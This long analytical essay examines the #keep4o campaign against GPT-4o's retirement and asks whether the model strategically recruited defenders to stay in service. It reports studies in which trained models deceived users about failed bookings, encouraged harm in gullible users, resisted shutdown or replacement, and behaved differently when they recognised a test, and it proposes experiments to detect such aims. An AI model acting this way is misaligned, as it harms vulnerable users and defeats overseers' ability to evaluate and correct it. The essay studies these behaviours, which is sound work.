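People who campaigned for GPT-4o often resent the question of how it influenced them, because the question implies that their judgement is a symptom of that influence. They say they lost something valuable with little or no warning and asked the company they were paying to give it back. Those who consider the campaigns legitimate pressure think OpenAI should have handled this like any other customer complaint, by weighing the users' loss against the cost and risk of keeping the model.

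The developer may still refuse. Patients who do well on a drug can fairly ask a regulator to keep it on sale. The regulator can still withdraw it because it injures other people, without first showing that it has impaired the patients' judgment.

### What users say they lost

The complaint about notice is the easiest to check. OpenAI gave no notice in August 2025 and fifteen days' notice in early 2026. According to the #keep4o press release, Altman also said in a livestream on 29 October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o". That is weaker than a promise, but people who renewed a subscription because of it have a fair grievance.

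Campaigners also argue that OpenAI encouraged the attachment it later found worrying. It launched GPT-4o with a demonstration of an empathetic, conversational assistant, and Altman posted the word "her", the title of a film in which a man falls in love with an AI. When OpenAI presented GPT-5, it had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, as Yiwen Wu recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. A week before the final retirement from ChatGPT, Altman said on a podcast that relationships with chatbots were now something to worry about more, according to Fortune. The campaign took this as a slur on its members. It describes GPT-4o as an accessibility aid that helps autistic and other neurodivergent people cope with daily life, and calls words like "addiction" and "delusion" insulting.

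#keep4o makes its own accusation of manipulation, alleging that after OpenAI announced the retirement, it changed GPT-4o's standing instructions so that the model would "frame the transition to a newer model as positive, safe, and beneficial". If that is right, OpenAI was using GPT-4o to shape users' opinion of its retirement. Anyone who worries about GPT-4o's influence on the campaign should worry about this too, and this influence would clearly be deliberate.

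The campaign's own figures deserve less weight. Its members surveyed 604 people, of whom 75% said that GPT-4o had increased their contact with other people and 1% that their social lives had got worse. People who answer a survey run by a campaign to save a model are likely to be people the model helped, so the survey shows that such users exist but not how common they are. The press release also reports that 47% had therapists who viewed their use positively, but it applies this figure to all respondents in one place and only to "accessibility users" in another. In either case, the figure relies on users' accounts of their therapists' opinions.

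### The objection to "brainwashing"

In the LessWrong discussion that Demski started, one participant objected to the talk of brainwashing. They argued that the idea came out of panics over cults and Communism, and that it assumed an outside force could make anyone believe anything. Real cults, they said, kept only a few per cent of their recruits and mostly won people over by offering something they valued. The participant thought a better comparison was someone who has been single for years, becomes infatuated with a person and moves to another city. The move may turn out very badly or very well, but that person has not brainwashed them.

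Someone replied that social conditioning plainly works, since in some societies 98% of people share a religion. That is a good answer to the claim that minds are hard to shape, but it does little to discredit the campaigners. If GPT-4o influenced people roughly as anthems and public prayer do, the influence was of a common kind, and people don't lose their say in public matters because they were raised in a faith.

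Another reply objected that describing GPT-4o as orchestrating the protests makes the protesters sound like helpless pawns, when they may just have asked it for advice. People who use a chatbot every day ask it for help with most things, including complaints about other companies.

According to the same reply, we can't tell from angry posts whether people have lost touch with reality or lost something good. GPT-4o may have led a few users badly astray and also been more emotionally attuned than its replacement, in which case most users gave up a real benefit because of harm to a minority. The evidence given for the benefit was a study of a chatbot built on the older GPT-3, in which several people said, unprompted, that it had kept them from suicide. That was a different product, and nobody can check what those people would otherwise have done. But the distinction is sound, and what the campaigners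 wrote helps somewhat in applying it.

### Posts from the first nine days

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts and marked which of ten themes each contained.

Of the posts sampled, 192 (13%) showed practical reliance and 402 (27%) showed attachment, including 93 that showed both. In total, 501 posts, or a third of the sample, showed at least one of the two. Nearly 59% of posts fitted none of the ten themes.

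More posts show both reliance and attachment than the roughly 52 expected if the two were unrelated. Longer posts have room for more themes, which may explain some of the difference. Part of it may also come from users whose reliance and attachment are connected, like the one who called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business". Sorting protesters into two groups therefore would not separate the ordinary loss of a tool from the loss that warmth added.

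Lai also asked why private disappointment became a public campaign. Lai used a keyword search to score how strongly each post expressed the loss of a choice, and to record whether the user framed the protest in terms of rights (consent, fairness, a say in decisions) or of grief and betrayal.

| Wording about lost choice | Posts | Protest about rights | Protest about grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
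| None, or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
| Explicit | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercive ("forced", "imposed") | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Lai concludes from this that the removal of choice was a key catalyst that turned individual grievances into collective protest, but the figures are too thin to support that. The 51.6% is 16 posts out of 31, and explicit wording without coercive terms made no difference. Someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a model on them is already close to making a complaint about rights, so the two measures partly capture the same attitude. By the table's figures, the search found no explicit mention of lost choice in more than nine in ten of the posts about rights, although it missed many such mentions. In describing the method, Lai says that the results are associations and do not establish a cause.

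The campaign's press release goes much further and presents the study as proof that people whose agency a company violates are twice as likely to join the resistance. Every post in the sample already carried the movement's hashtag, so the study cannot show who is more likely to join.

Lai also argues, more persuasively, that users protested because they could not take their companions to a competitor. The economist Albert Hirschman observed that dissatisfied people can leave ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Many GPT-4o users believed that their companion existed only in that model. One wrote of a persona called Rui that "without the 4o, he's not Rui". If Lai is right, a developer could reduce protest by making it easier to leave. Lai suggests archives, optional continued access and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to another model.

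### Eight months of demands

Wu's study, released in August 2026 before peer review, is larger but uses a coarser method. Wu gathered 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. About 57,000 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it.

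| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support, continuity of a relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

A post could count towards two reasons. Warmth would most directly explain the first two reasons in the table, and 54% of the posts gave at least one of them. Warmth may still have played a part in the other 46%, since someone who misses a companion may find it less embarrassing to argue about consumer rights. Wu warns that the posts contain the reasons people state in public, which may differ from their motives.

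Users demanded more than the model's return. In 46% of the 27,560 posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they wanted access restored or maintained, and in 21% they opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as switching sensitive messages to another model. In about 1% they wanted compensation or similar redress. Only 5,132 posts contained a demand for access alone.

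Granting some of these demands would reduce safety more than granting others. An honest explanation never delays an urgent withdrawal, and a developer can promise longer notice for ordinary retirements while reserving the right to act at once in an emergency. The press release also asks for a "Safety Waiver" from the switching, which would remove a safeguard. It is consistent to think that users are entitled to ask for all of this and that OpenAI should refuse the waiver.

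Like other hashtag research, the study leaves out everyone who lost GPT-4o and did not post. The 6,270 accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so committed campaigners count for more than occasional ones. Wu has also not finished checking the classification. On 200 posts, agreement between one human reader and a majority of five language models on the main reasons ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet checked the demands in the same way. Differences of a few percentage points between categories therefore mean little.

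### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Campaigners often claimed that GPT-4o's successors lacked its empathy. If they were wrong, their judgement of what they had lost would seem less reliable. Keeman and Keeman found almost the same empathy scores for GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, and think the campaign misdiagnosed the change. They also describe the protest as a grief reaction, which is hard to reconcile with the many posts about work, rights and poor replacements.

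A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side of the scripted conversations, eight about mental health and six in which the chatbot acted as a companion, and the three models gave 2,100 replies in all. If the models were equally empathetic, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance about 11.5% of the time. So the study did not detect a difference in empathy, which doesn't show that there was none.

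The study's design may also have hidden the difference users noticed. All three models had instructions to "be warm", whereas users in August 2025 were comparing the models without that instruction. A model that is cool by default may still be able to act warmly on request. GPT-5-mini is also the smallest model of its generation, and many campaigners were paying customers with access to larger ones.

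Keeman and Keeman suggest that users remembered GPT-4o's best moments. People tend to judge an experience by its most intense point and its end, and GPT-4o's scores varied more than GPT-5-mini's. The difference was large for noticing crises (a standard deviation of 2.26 points against 1.03) but small for empathy (0.73 against 0.63). The third model, o4-mini, varied most in empathy but never had a following like GPT-4o's. Keeman and Keeman answer that few consumers used o4-mini for conversation. This is plausible, but it means that their explanation depends on who talked to the model as much as on what the model did.

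The study more seriously challenges users' judgement of dangers they would not see. In a conversation with a lonely retiree who was coming to depend on the chatbot, GPT-4o's score for noticing a crisis fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10. A real retiree would probably not have noticed this lapse and might have remembered the conversation as kind. Users are good at judging how a model treats them but poor at noticing what it overlooks. Still, their preference was not simply a mistake, because GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice in a conversation about panic attacks, while GPT-5-mini scored only 7.64.

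### Protests over other products

Products that people defended for reasons other than warmth can help test how much warmth explains. Standard Voice is a ChatGPT feature that turns speech into text, has a model write an answer and reads the answer aloud. OpenAI planned to remove it in September 2025 but changed its mind on 9 September and acknowledged that users valued the older experience, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’*. This was the second time in about a month that OpenAI gave way to its users.

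Some of that protest had little to do with warmth. The forum post *Standard Voice retirement will break workflows for Pro users* praised Standard Voice for accurate answers, called the newer voice "unhelpfully stylized" and asked OpenAI for a plain mode. Other users sounded more like GPT-4o's defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* quoted one who was devastated at losing a voice called Cove after more than a year.

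In November 2026 OpenAI tried again, announcing that it would retire Standard Voice and its successor, Advanced Voice, on 11 December. This would leave only GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. Critics complain that GPT-Live interrupts, loses track of the conversation and says too little, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-Live* (2026), and some paying customers have threatened to cancel. A petition asks OpenAI to make Standard Voice and its nine original voices permanent. One user had found the voice Vale comforting for years and thought that GPT-Live's version was not the same. Long familiarity could explain that fondness even if OpenAI had never used ratings to choose the voice.

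GPT-4.5's retirement was quieter. In May 2026 OpenAI, citing limited usage, gave thirty days' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT and ninety days' notice for o3, a reasoning model. TechRadar's *OpenAI tourne discrètement la page GPT-4 dans ChatGPT* (2026) quoted a user who still considered GPT-4.5 the best model for writing. The article attributed such regret to personality, but the remark it quoted was about ability. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reported similar complaints in November, when fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior.

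| Withdrawal | Notice | Main complaints | Does warmth explain them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Lost companion, disrupted work, no choice | In part |
| Standard Voice, September 2025 | About 30 days | Less accurate answers, familiar voices | Weakly |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days | Quality of writing | Weakly |
| Standard and Advanced Voice, December 2026 | 31 days | Interruptions, shorter answers, familiar voices | Unclear for the voices, weakly for the rest |

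Users can also be fond of a model without pressuring its developer. Admirers of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired in July 2025, held a funeral for it in San Francisco that August. They asked little of Anthropic by holding a funeral, and it is unclear whether training on user approval contributed to their fondness.

These cases show that people protest, and that OpenAI sometimes yields, even when warmth is at most a small part of the reason. They don't rule out that warmth contributed to the defence of GPT-4o. That protest was much larger, but GPT-4o had also been ChatGPT's default for 451 days by Wu's count, longer than any model except the original, while only paying customers could use GPT-4.5 by the end. More people would have mourned GPT-4o even if its users were no more attached than those of other models. A fair comparison would count protesters per regular user for models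 retired with similar notice and equally good replacements, but nobody has published those numbers.

### Whether attached users can judge their own attachment

Months of using a chatbot can change the preferences by which a person judges it. This was already a problem for Tarsney's definition, and it is a bigger one for the argument from users' autonomy. Suppose a chatbot has praised a man every evening for a year, and he sincerely says it is good for him. If his endorsement is the evidence that nobody should interfere, and the chatbot helped form the standards behind it, the argument seems circular.

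The usual reply is that friendship and habit also shape people's tastes. A friend of ten years has helped to form a person's sense of humour and idea of a good evening. Someone who runs every morning has learned to like a discomfort she used to hate. Nobody expects people to judge their own friendships or habits as a stranger would, and a stranger would miss most of what makes them valuable. The same objection would also apply to OpenAI's staff, since years in a company that profits from replacing old models with new ones have presumably shaped their judgement.

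The accusation could also become impossible to answer. If critics treat both a user's distress and her calm, reasoned defence as evidence that the model has captured her, nothing she could say would count in her favour.

This reply refutes the claim that a judgement is worthless because an attachment shaped it. It works less well as a defence of chatbots, because friendships come with checks that a chatbot may lack. Friends have their own needs, they get bored and disagree, and other people notice when a friendship turns bad. Also, no company picked the friend from several versions after testing which one people liked best.

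It is more useful to ask whether a user's judgement still responds to evidence than whether something has shaped it. If it does respond, she might be able to name things the model does badly, for example, or be willing to switch to another model that helped her as much. People can also fail these tests when judging a friend or a habit, and many of GPT-4o's defenders would probably pass.

GPT-4o's retirement also allows a rough experiment. Most campaigners have been without the model in ChatGPT since February 2026, so researchers could ask them now whether it was good for them and compare the answers with what the same people posted at the time. If many had changed their minds, their earlier judgement had probably depended on their attachment. If most had not, that would count somewhat in the campaigners' favour, although grief can outlast the influence that caused it and some people kept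 using GPT-4o through the API. The slow decline in posts that Wu recorded after the retirement does not settle the question, since people also stop posting when they give up.

Even a user with excellent judgement about her own life can decide only for herself. She can accept the risk that GPT-4o will miss a warning sign in her own messages, but not on behalf of a 17-year-old who is telling the same model about self-harm. A developer could respect her choice and protect the 17-year-old by keeping the model only for adults who understand the risks, if it can reliably identify them.

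## Whether a strategic aim can be told apart from a selected disposition

The four positions disagree partly about values, but they also depend on the factual question of whether anyone can distinguish a model that wins defenders in order to stay in service from one that training simply made likeable. Supporters of a narrow safety case need an answer to set its scope, and people who care mainly about outcomes need one to choose a remedy.

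### What each hypothesis predicts

A warm model and a scheming one could send the same friendly message, so researchers have to look at how a model's behaviour changes with the situation.

| Situation | If warmth is only a selected disposition | If the model aims to stay in service |
|---|---|---|
| A user mentions the model's retirement | Warmth rises about as much as for any other loss | Warmth rises more than for other losses |
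| Nobody has mentioned retirement | The model seldom raises it, except when playing a character who would | The model raises it in unrelated conversations |
| The user could influence the decision | No special effort | More effort than with other users |
| The model's survival is assured | Ordinary warmth continues | Ordinary warmth falls, unless it also serves another aim |

Users who mention a chatbot's retirement are often sad about it, and a warm chatbot responds to sadness with more warmth. To test any of the four predictions, researchers would therefore have to compare the chatbot's response to its own retirement with its response to a user's favourite café closing, or to another company retiring a chatbot.

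A version of GPT-4o finished in November 2024 could not have learned from its training data that OpenAI would withdraw it the following August, only from a user or the web. It could still talk about being switched off because it was playing a character in a story. That character's fear of death should disappear when the user changes the subject to spreadsheets, whereas a real aim to avoid shutdown should sometimes come up there too.

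Treating some users differently is also ambiguous evidence of a strategic aim. A model that seeks approval might make more effort with users who reward flattery, but those users rarely decide which models to keep. Favoring the people who do decide could suggest strategy, but chatbots may also defer to anyone who sounds important. A fair test would compare how a model treats an OpenAI manager with how it treats, say, a hospital manager of the same rank.

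The last prediction is the easiest to misread, because any competent model would stop suggesting petitions once its survival was assured, whether or not its warmth had been strategic. A better test is whether the model also becomes less warm in conversations about other things. The formal definition of intention implies that even this test would miss a model that aimed for both approval and survival, since it could stay warm to win approval.

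A model that uses warmth strategically to avoid retirement might be as warm to everyone as a model whose warmth was selected for engagement, since it could not know which users would later defend it. Observation alone would then not distinguish the two. A researcher would have to change whether warmth helps the model avoid retirement and see whether the model becomes more or less warm.

### The test in *Discovering Agents*

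Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule of behaviour, if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on a strip of three icy squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right. With probability 0.75 it ends up where it meant to go, and otherwise it slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chance of getting it is therefore

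- going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

If someone swaps the two probabilities for the cheese, these figures swap too. A mouse that learns of the change will start going left, which is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese. A clockwork mouse that always turned right would have done equally well before the swap, but it would keep turning right afterwards.

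Whether a system counts as an agent under this test can depend on how much of its history one includes. A thermostat already on the wall would not adapt if the heater started to cool the room, so it does not count as an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The finished policy will not adapt, but retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

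Language models are a harder case than thermostats because a chatbot may change its answer as soon as a user tells it that its actions now have different effects, even though its weights stay the same. A researcher therefore has to test the model by telling it about a change, and test the training process by making the change and retraining.

GPT-4o's training very probably passes the test with respect to approval. If users had disliked flattery, they would have pressed thumbs-down and training would have made the model less flattering. There is no sign that it passes with respect to retirement, because no known reward signal would have changed if OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-4o forever or to ignore every petition.

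A larger process that includes the later levels of selection might pass the test. If OpenAI kept and copied the models that users defended, a firm policy of ignoring protest would lead to different models. The process as a whole would therefore aim at survival, even if none of the models it produced did.

Such an aim can be easy to overlook. Earlier researchers had suggested stopping recommender systems from nudging people towards extreme views by rewarding them for the clicks that a model of the user predicted, not for real clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such predictors from data on past users. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the predictions and what the system learned to recommend. The system would still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake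 by dropping thumbs-up ratings from training while keeping a scoring model built from earlier ratings.

The method's result also depends on which variables a researcher includes. If the researcher leaves out the variable a system optimises but includes one of its causes, the method identifies that cause as the goal. Someone who recorded users' attachment to GPT-4o but not their ratings could conclude that training optimised for attachment, when attachment mattered only because it improved the ratings.

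### GPT-4o's part in the campaign

Roon, the OpenAI researcher who later called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, gives the most direct testimony. In August 2025 he wrote that he had received quite a few private messages asking him to bring the model back, and that "many of the messages are clearly written by 4o". The Bluesky thread *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal* preserves his posts.

Roon had at least read the messages, but he gave no count and seems to have recognised GPT-4o by its style. Another user replied that the scary thing was that GPT-4o hadn't written them. That user gave no evidence either and had presumably not seen the messages. Still, people who talk to a chatbot every day may begin to write like it, and a reader could then mistake these people's writing for the chatbot's.

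Even if Roon was right about every message, the messages would barely help to tell the two hypotheses apart. In an example with invented figures, a reader might start with a 1% suspicion that GPT-4o plotted to save itself. The reader might also put the chance of seeing many appeals in its style at 95% if it did plot, and at 80% if it only helped users who asked. The messages should then raise the reader's suspicion from 1% to about 1.2%.

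The LessWrong commenter who made the stronger claim, that GPT-4o orchestrated the campaign, also relied on writing style and conceded that the impression was unscientific. Different users' conversations shared no memory, so copies of GPT-4o could act together only through a common tendency or through text that people carried from one chat to another.

The simpler reading is that upset users asked GPT-4o for help, which requires no such coordination. Users had their own reasons to protest and hardly needed a chatbot's encouragement. For example, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* quotes a post that credited GPT-4o with saving its writer from anxiety and depression.

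The timing fits this reading but does not prove it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that daily posts peaked when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o and again around its final retirement. News of these events would have reached a scheming model through its users at about the same time as it reached everyone else, so a campaign by the model could have followed the same pattern.

The study did not investigate who or what had written the posts. It found 3,563 in which users objected to stigmatising portrayals, a category that included having their posts dismissed as spam or the work of fake accounts. There appears to be no controlled study of GPT-4o's part in the campaign. When Keeman and Keeman wrote in March 2026, they knew of no published study that had measured the claims behind #keep4o, and their own experiment did not cover how GPT-4o reacted to its retirement.

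On this evidence, GPT-4o probably helped to write a good many appeals, and nobody has shown that it started the campaign or steered it.

### Models that learned to single out susceptible users

The best-known experiment on what training on user approval can produce is reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). Dassanayake and colleagues cited it as evidence that models manipulate strategically. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, let it talk to more simulated users and repeated the cycle.

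The conversations had 128,000 different openings and were of four kinds: users wanted something like therapy, a ticket booking, advice about a risky choice or a talk about politics. When every user rewarded bad answers, the model learned to give them within a few cycles. In the booking conversations, for example, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through, because users disliked hearing about errors.

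Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only a minority of users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug abuse or violence. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When they made up just 2% of users, the model still learned to encourage such behavior in them while treating the other 98% properly. The result held even when the notes did not call anyone gullible. Training on ratings also made Google's Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

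Ordinary tests could easily miss this. The model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. A test on 100 randomly chosen users would have about a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

This targeting does not suggest a wish to survive, though it looks purposeful. In the therapy conversations, the model gave one reply and got one rating, and its reward did not depend on whether it was kept in service. It targeted people whose ratings it could raise, and they may have had no influence over its developer. A plan to avoid retirement would take months to succeed. When Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the model was not much more harmful than with one or two.

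The training process plainly passes Kenton and colleagues' test with respect to ratings, because different users produced a different model. Whether the finished model passes is less clear. It treated gullible people differently from others, but it had learned to do so during training. Like the clockwork mouse that keeps turning right, it would presumably keep encouraging gullible people even if they started to punish bad encouragement.

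Williams and colleagues also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, though it often allowed for deceiving users for their supposed good. This written reasoning may not show how the model reached its answers, even where it appears to express an intention to manipulate. The researchers concluded only that training had shifted it towards whatever earned reward.

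### Newer studies of self-protection

More recent research looks at self-protection directly. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports that some models interfere with shutdown in laboratory tests. A model that can do this in a laboratory could still be popular for unrelated reasons, so judging GPT-4o's case requires evidence about how models treat users and talk about their own replacement.

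*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) comes closer to telling a strategic aim apart from a selected disposition. It uses a benchmark of 1,000 invented software upgrades. Each model is given the same performance figures twice, once in the role of the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, and is asked whether the upgrade should go ahead. A model's score is the percentage of scenarios in which it favors staying when it is the system in use and switching when it is the replacement. Of the 23 models tested, 13 scored above 40%. GPT-5.2 scored 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5%. GPT-4o was not tested.

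Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge the same upgrades as outsiders. In the replacement role, models mostly agreed with the verdicts they gave as outsiders, but in the role of the system in use, the most biased models agreed with them much less. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from resistance to being replaced. But a model told it is the current system may simply argue the case its role seems to call for, and the researchers say that their measure does not reveal motives. A low score is also ambiguous, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 often accepted replacement by models with worse results and may just have been deferential.

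*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) suggests that a choice between strategic aim and selected disposition is too simple. The study trained models on statements about what they are, with no preferences, intentions or actions in the training data. One version learned that it was its weights and would end when they no longer existed, and another that it was a single running instance. When someone proposed to end what a model took itself to be, the first version refused 45 percentage points more often than the original model, and the second 52 points more often. Neither became more protective in general, and resistance fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons involving things a model did not identify with.

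These models protected themselves although nobody had trained them to value survival or rewarded them for staying in service. Many of GPT-4o's users believed that their companion existed only in that model, and some presumably told it so. It is unknown whether being told this in conversation has the same effect as being trained on it, but it could explain some pleas for survival without assuming a long-term plan or selection for engagement.

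### An experiment to separate the hypotheses

A good experiment would vary whose retirement is at stake and whether the outcome can still be changed. In every conversation, the user is fond of a chatbot that its developer had planned to retire. This is the model under test in half the conversations and another company's chatbot in the rest. The user then mentions either that the decision is still open or that the developer has guaranteed the chatbot's future. Raters record whether the model suggests a petition, a complaint or some other action that the user didn't ask for.

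| Invented results: share of conversations in which the model suggests action | Decision open | Survival guaranteed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm model, its own retirement | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Warm model, another chatbot's retirement | 28% | 8% | 20 points |
| Strategic model, its own retirement | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Strategic model, another chatbot's retirement | 28% | 8% | 20 points |

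The warm model suggests action less often once a chatbot is safe, and the drop is the same for both chatbots. In this example, the strategic model's rate rises by an extra 15 percentage points only when its own future is undecided. With 1,000 independent conversations for each combination, the margin of error on that figure would be about 5 points either way, so the effect would be easy to detect.

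Even without a strategic aim, a sycophantic model might work harder to save the chatbot the user is talking to, because that is the one the user is thinking about. A second part of the experiment should therefore put the news about retirement in a background note and have the user ask for help with something else, such as a spreadsheet. If the model were friendlier when its retirement was undecided, and even friendlier to users with a say in the decision, that would be hard to explain as a selected disposition.

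The guarantee also has to cover whatever the model might care about. The self-concept study suggests this could be its weights, the present conversation or a particular character. A promise to archive the weights would not reassure a model that identified with the character, so researchers would need several versions of the guarantee.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a language model to pose as users of companion apps and sorted the apps' manipulative replies to a farewell into six tactics. These included making users feel that they were leaving too soon and implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot. A model that begs users to stay every evening may beg at its retirement out of the same habit. The experiment should therefore include, for comparison, users who are only going on holiday.

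Researchers also need to check that the experiment would detect an aim if one existed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes prompts about an assistant that argues against its replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or irreplaceable capabilities. Raters could use these arguments as a checklist. The check should use a model with secret instructions to stay in service by whatever means it can find, because a model trained only to repeat the arguments would have acquired another habit, not an aim.

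So far the experiment tests only finished models. To test the selection process, researchers could train two families of small models on simulated users' ratings. In one family, they would choose each generation's parent by approval alone. In the other, among equally approved models, they would favour those that users had defended against retirement. If only the second family became better at winning defenders, the process would have selected for that ability. The researchers could then give the finished models the guarantee of survival. If this didn't change the models' behaviour, the aim of winning defenders would belong to the selection process, and the test would have found no evidence that the models had it too.

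People outside OpenAI have little time left to test GPT-4o, because its last general-purpose snapshots leave the API in January 2027. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI had not released a fixed snapshot of any 2025 version by August 2026, so outsiders would be testing a related version rather than the one people campaigned for.

### Models that recognise the test

A strategic model that suspected a test would have good reason to behave like a merely warm one. If the strategic model in the table recognised 80% of the conversations as tests and hid its extra effort in them, the 15-point effect would shrink to 3 points and fall within the margin of error. Finding no effect would then be weak evidence that the model had no strategic aim, and even weaker evidence if the model were more capable.

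Migliarini and colleagues' results help illustrate the problem. They added a line announcing an evaluation to the instructions of two versions of Qwen3-30B. The bias score of the version that reasons before answering fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the score of the version that answers directly hardly changed. The drop is suggestive at best, because the reasoning version's score had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs even without the added line.

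A model that recognises a test can also appear to have an aim when it has none, because stories about machines that refuse to die are common and it may imitate them. Researchers could check for this by asking the model, in a separate set of conversations, to describe what is happening, and then comparing the conversations it describes as suspicious with those it describes as real. However, a model hiding an aim might also hide that it had recognised the test.

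Real conversations from August 2025 and early 2026 would avoid most of these problems, because the users were not running a test. With those users' consent, OpenAI or an outside auditor could check whether the user or GPT-4o was first to mention retirement or propose a campaign, and whether GPT-4o went first more often with journalists or OpenAI staff than with other users who were equally upset. Many users can export their own chats, but volunteers from the campaign would be a poor sample. Only OpenAI could draw a random sample, which would be limited to the conversations it has kept.

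## What laws and company safety frameworks require

Nobody can reliably show that a popular chatbot has a strategic aim, so a law that required such proof would be hard to enforce. The European Union's AI Act, which binds companies that offer AI systems in the EU, avoids this problem by also prohibiting some influence that nobody intended. Voluntary company frameworks more often focus on an aim, which may belong to a person misusing the model rather than to the model itself.

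### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has banned AI systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. Because the ban covers effects as well as objectives, a company can break it without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

A distorting effect is not enough by itself, however. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

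- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect of these techniques is to appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The resulting behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

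It must also be plausible that the technique led to the decision and that the decision led to the harm. The ban therefore tests both process and outcome, and does not require intent. The European Commission published the guidelines on 4 February 2025. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers* reports that a Commission official told reporters they are not legally binding. A court could therefore interpret the article differently.

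The European Commission takes the word "purposefully" to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if neither the provider nor the system intends harm. It adds that the ban covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system might learn manipulation from examples in its training data, a point for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' paper on defining manipulation. Or it might learn to win good ratings by manipulating the people who give them. OpenAI thinks something close to this happened in April 2025, when a reward signal based on users' ratings probably made GPT-4o more flattering.

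The guidelines exempt manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against any reasonably likely significant harm. OpenAI could argue that flattery was an incidental result of training a helpful assistant. A regulator could answer that a tendency strengthened by a reward signal is not incidental, even if nobody wanted it. The guidelines do not settle this, but under the exception the model's aim matters less than what the company did about a known risk.

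The European Commission makes the same shift when it discusses harm. It considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether the company acted to prevent it, which resembles the legal idea of negligence.

### Whether a campaign to keep a model would meet the conditions

Suppose a woman in Lisbon has talked to a warm chatbot every evening for a year. When its developer announces that it will retire the chatbot, she signs a petition against the retirement. The developer offers the chatbot in the EU, so the market condition holds.

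The European Commission treats a companion app as outside the ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques if its humanlike design makes it more appealing but it isn't otherwise manipulative in a way likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A chatbot that falsely told a user it would suffer when switched off would be much more likely to fall under the ban, because deceptive techniques include presenting false information that deceives people. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, so it avoids Klenk's objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence.

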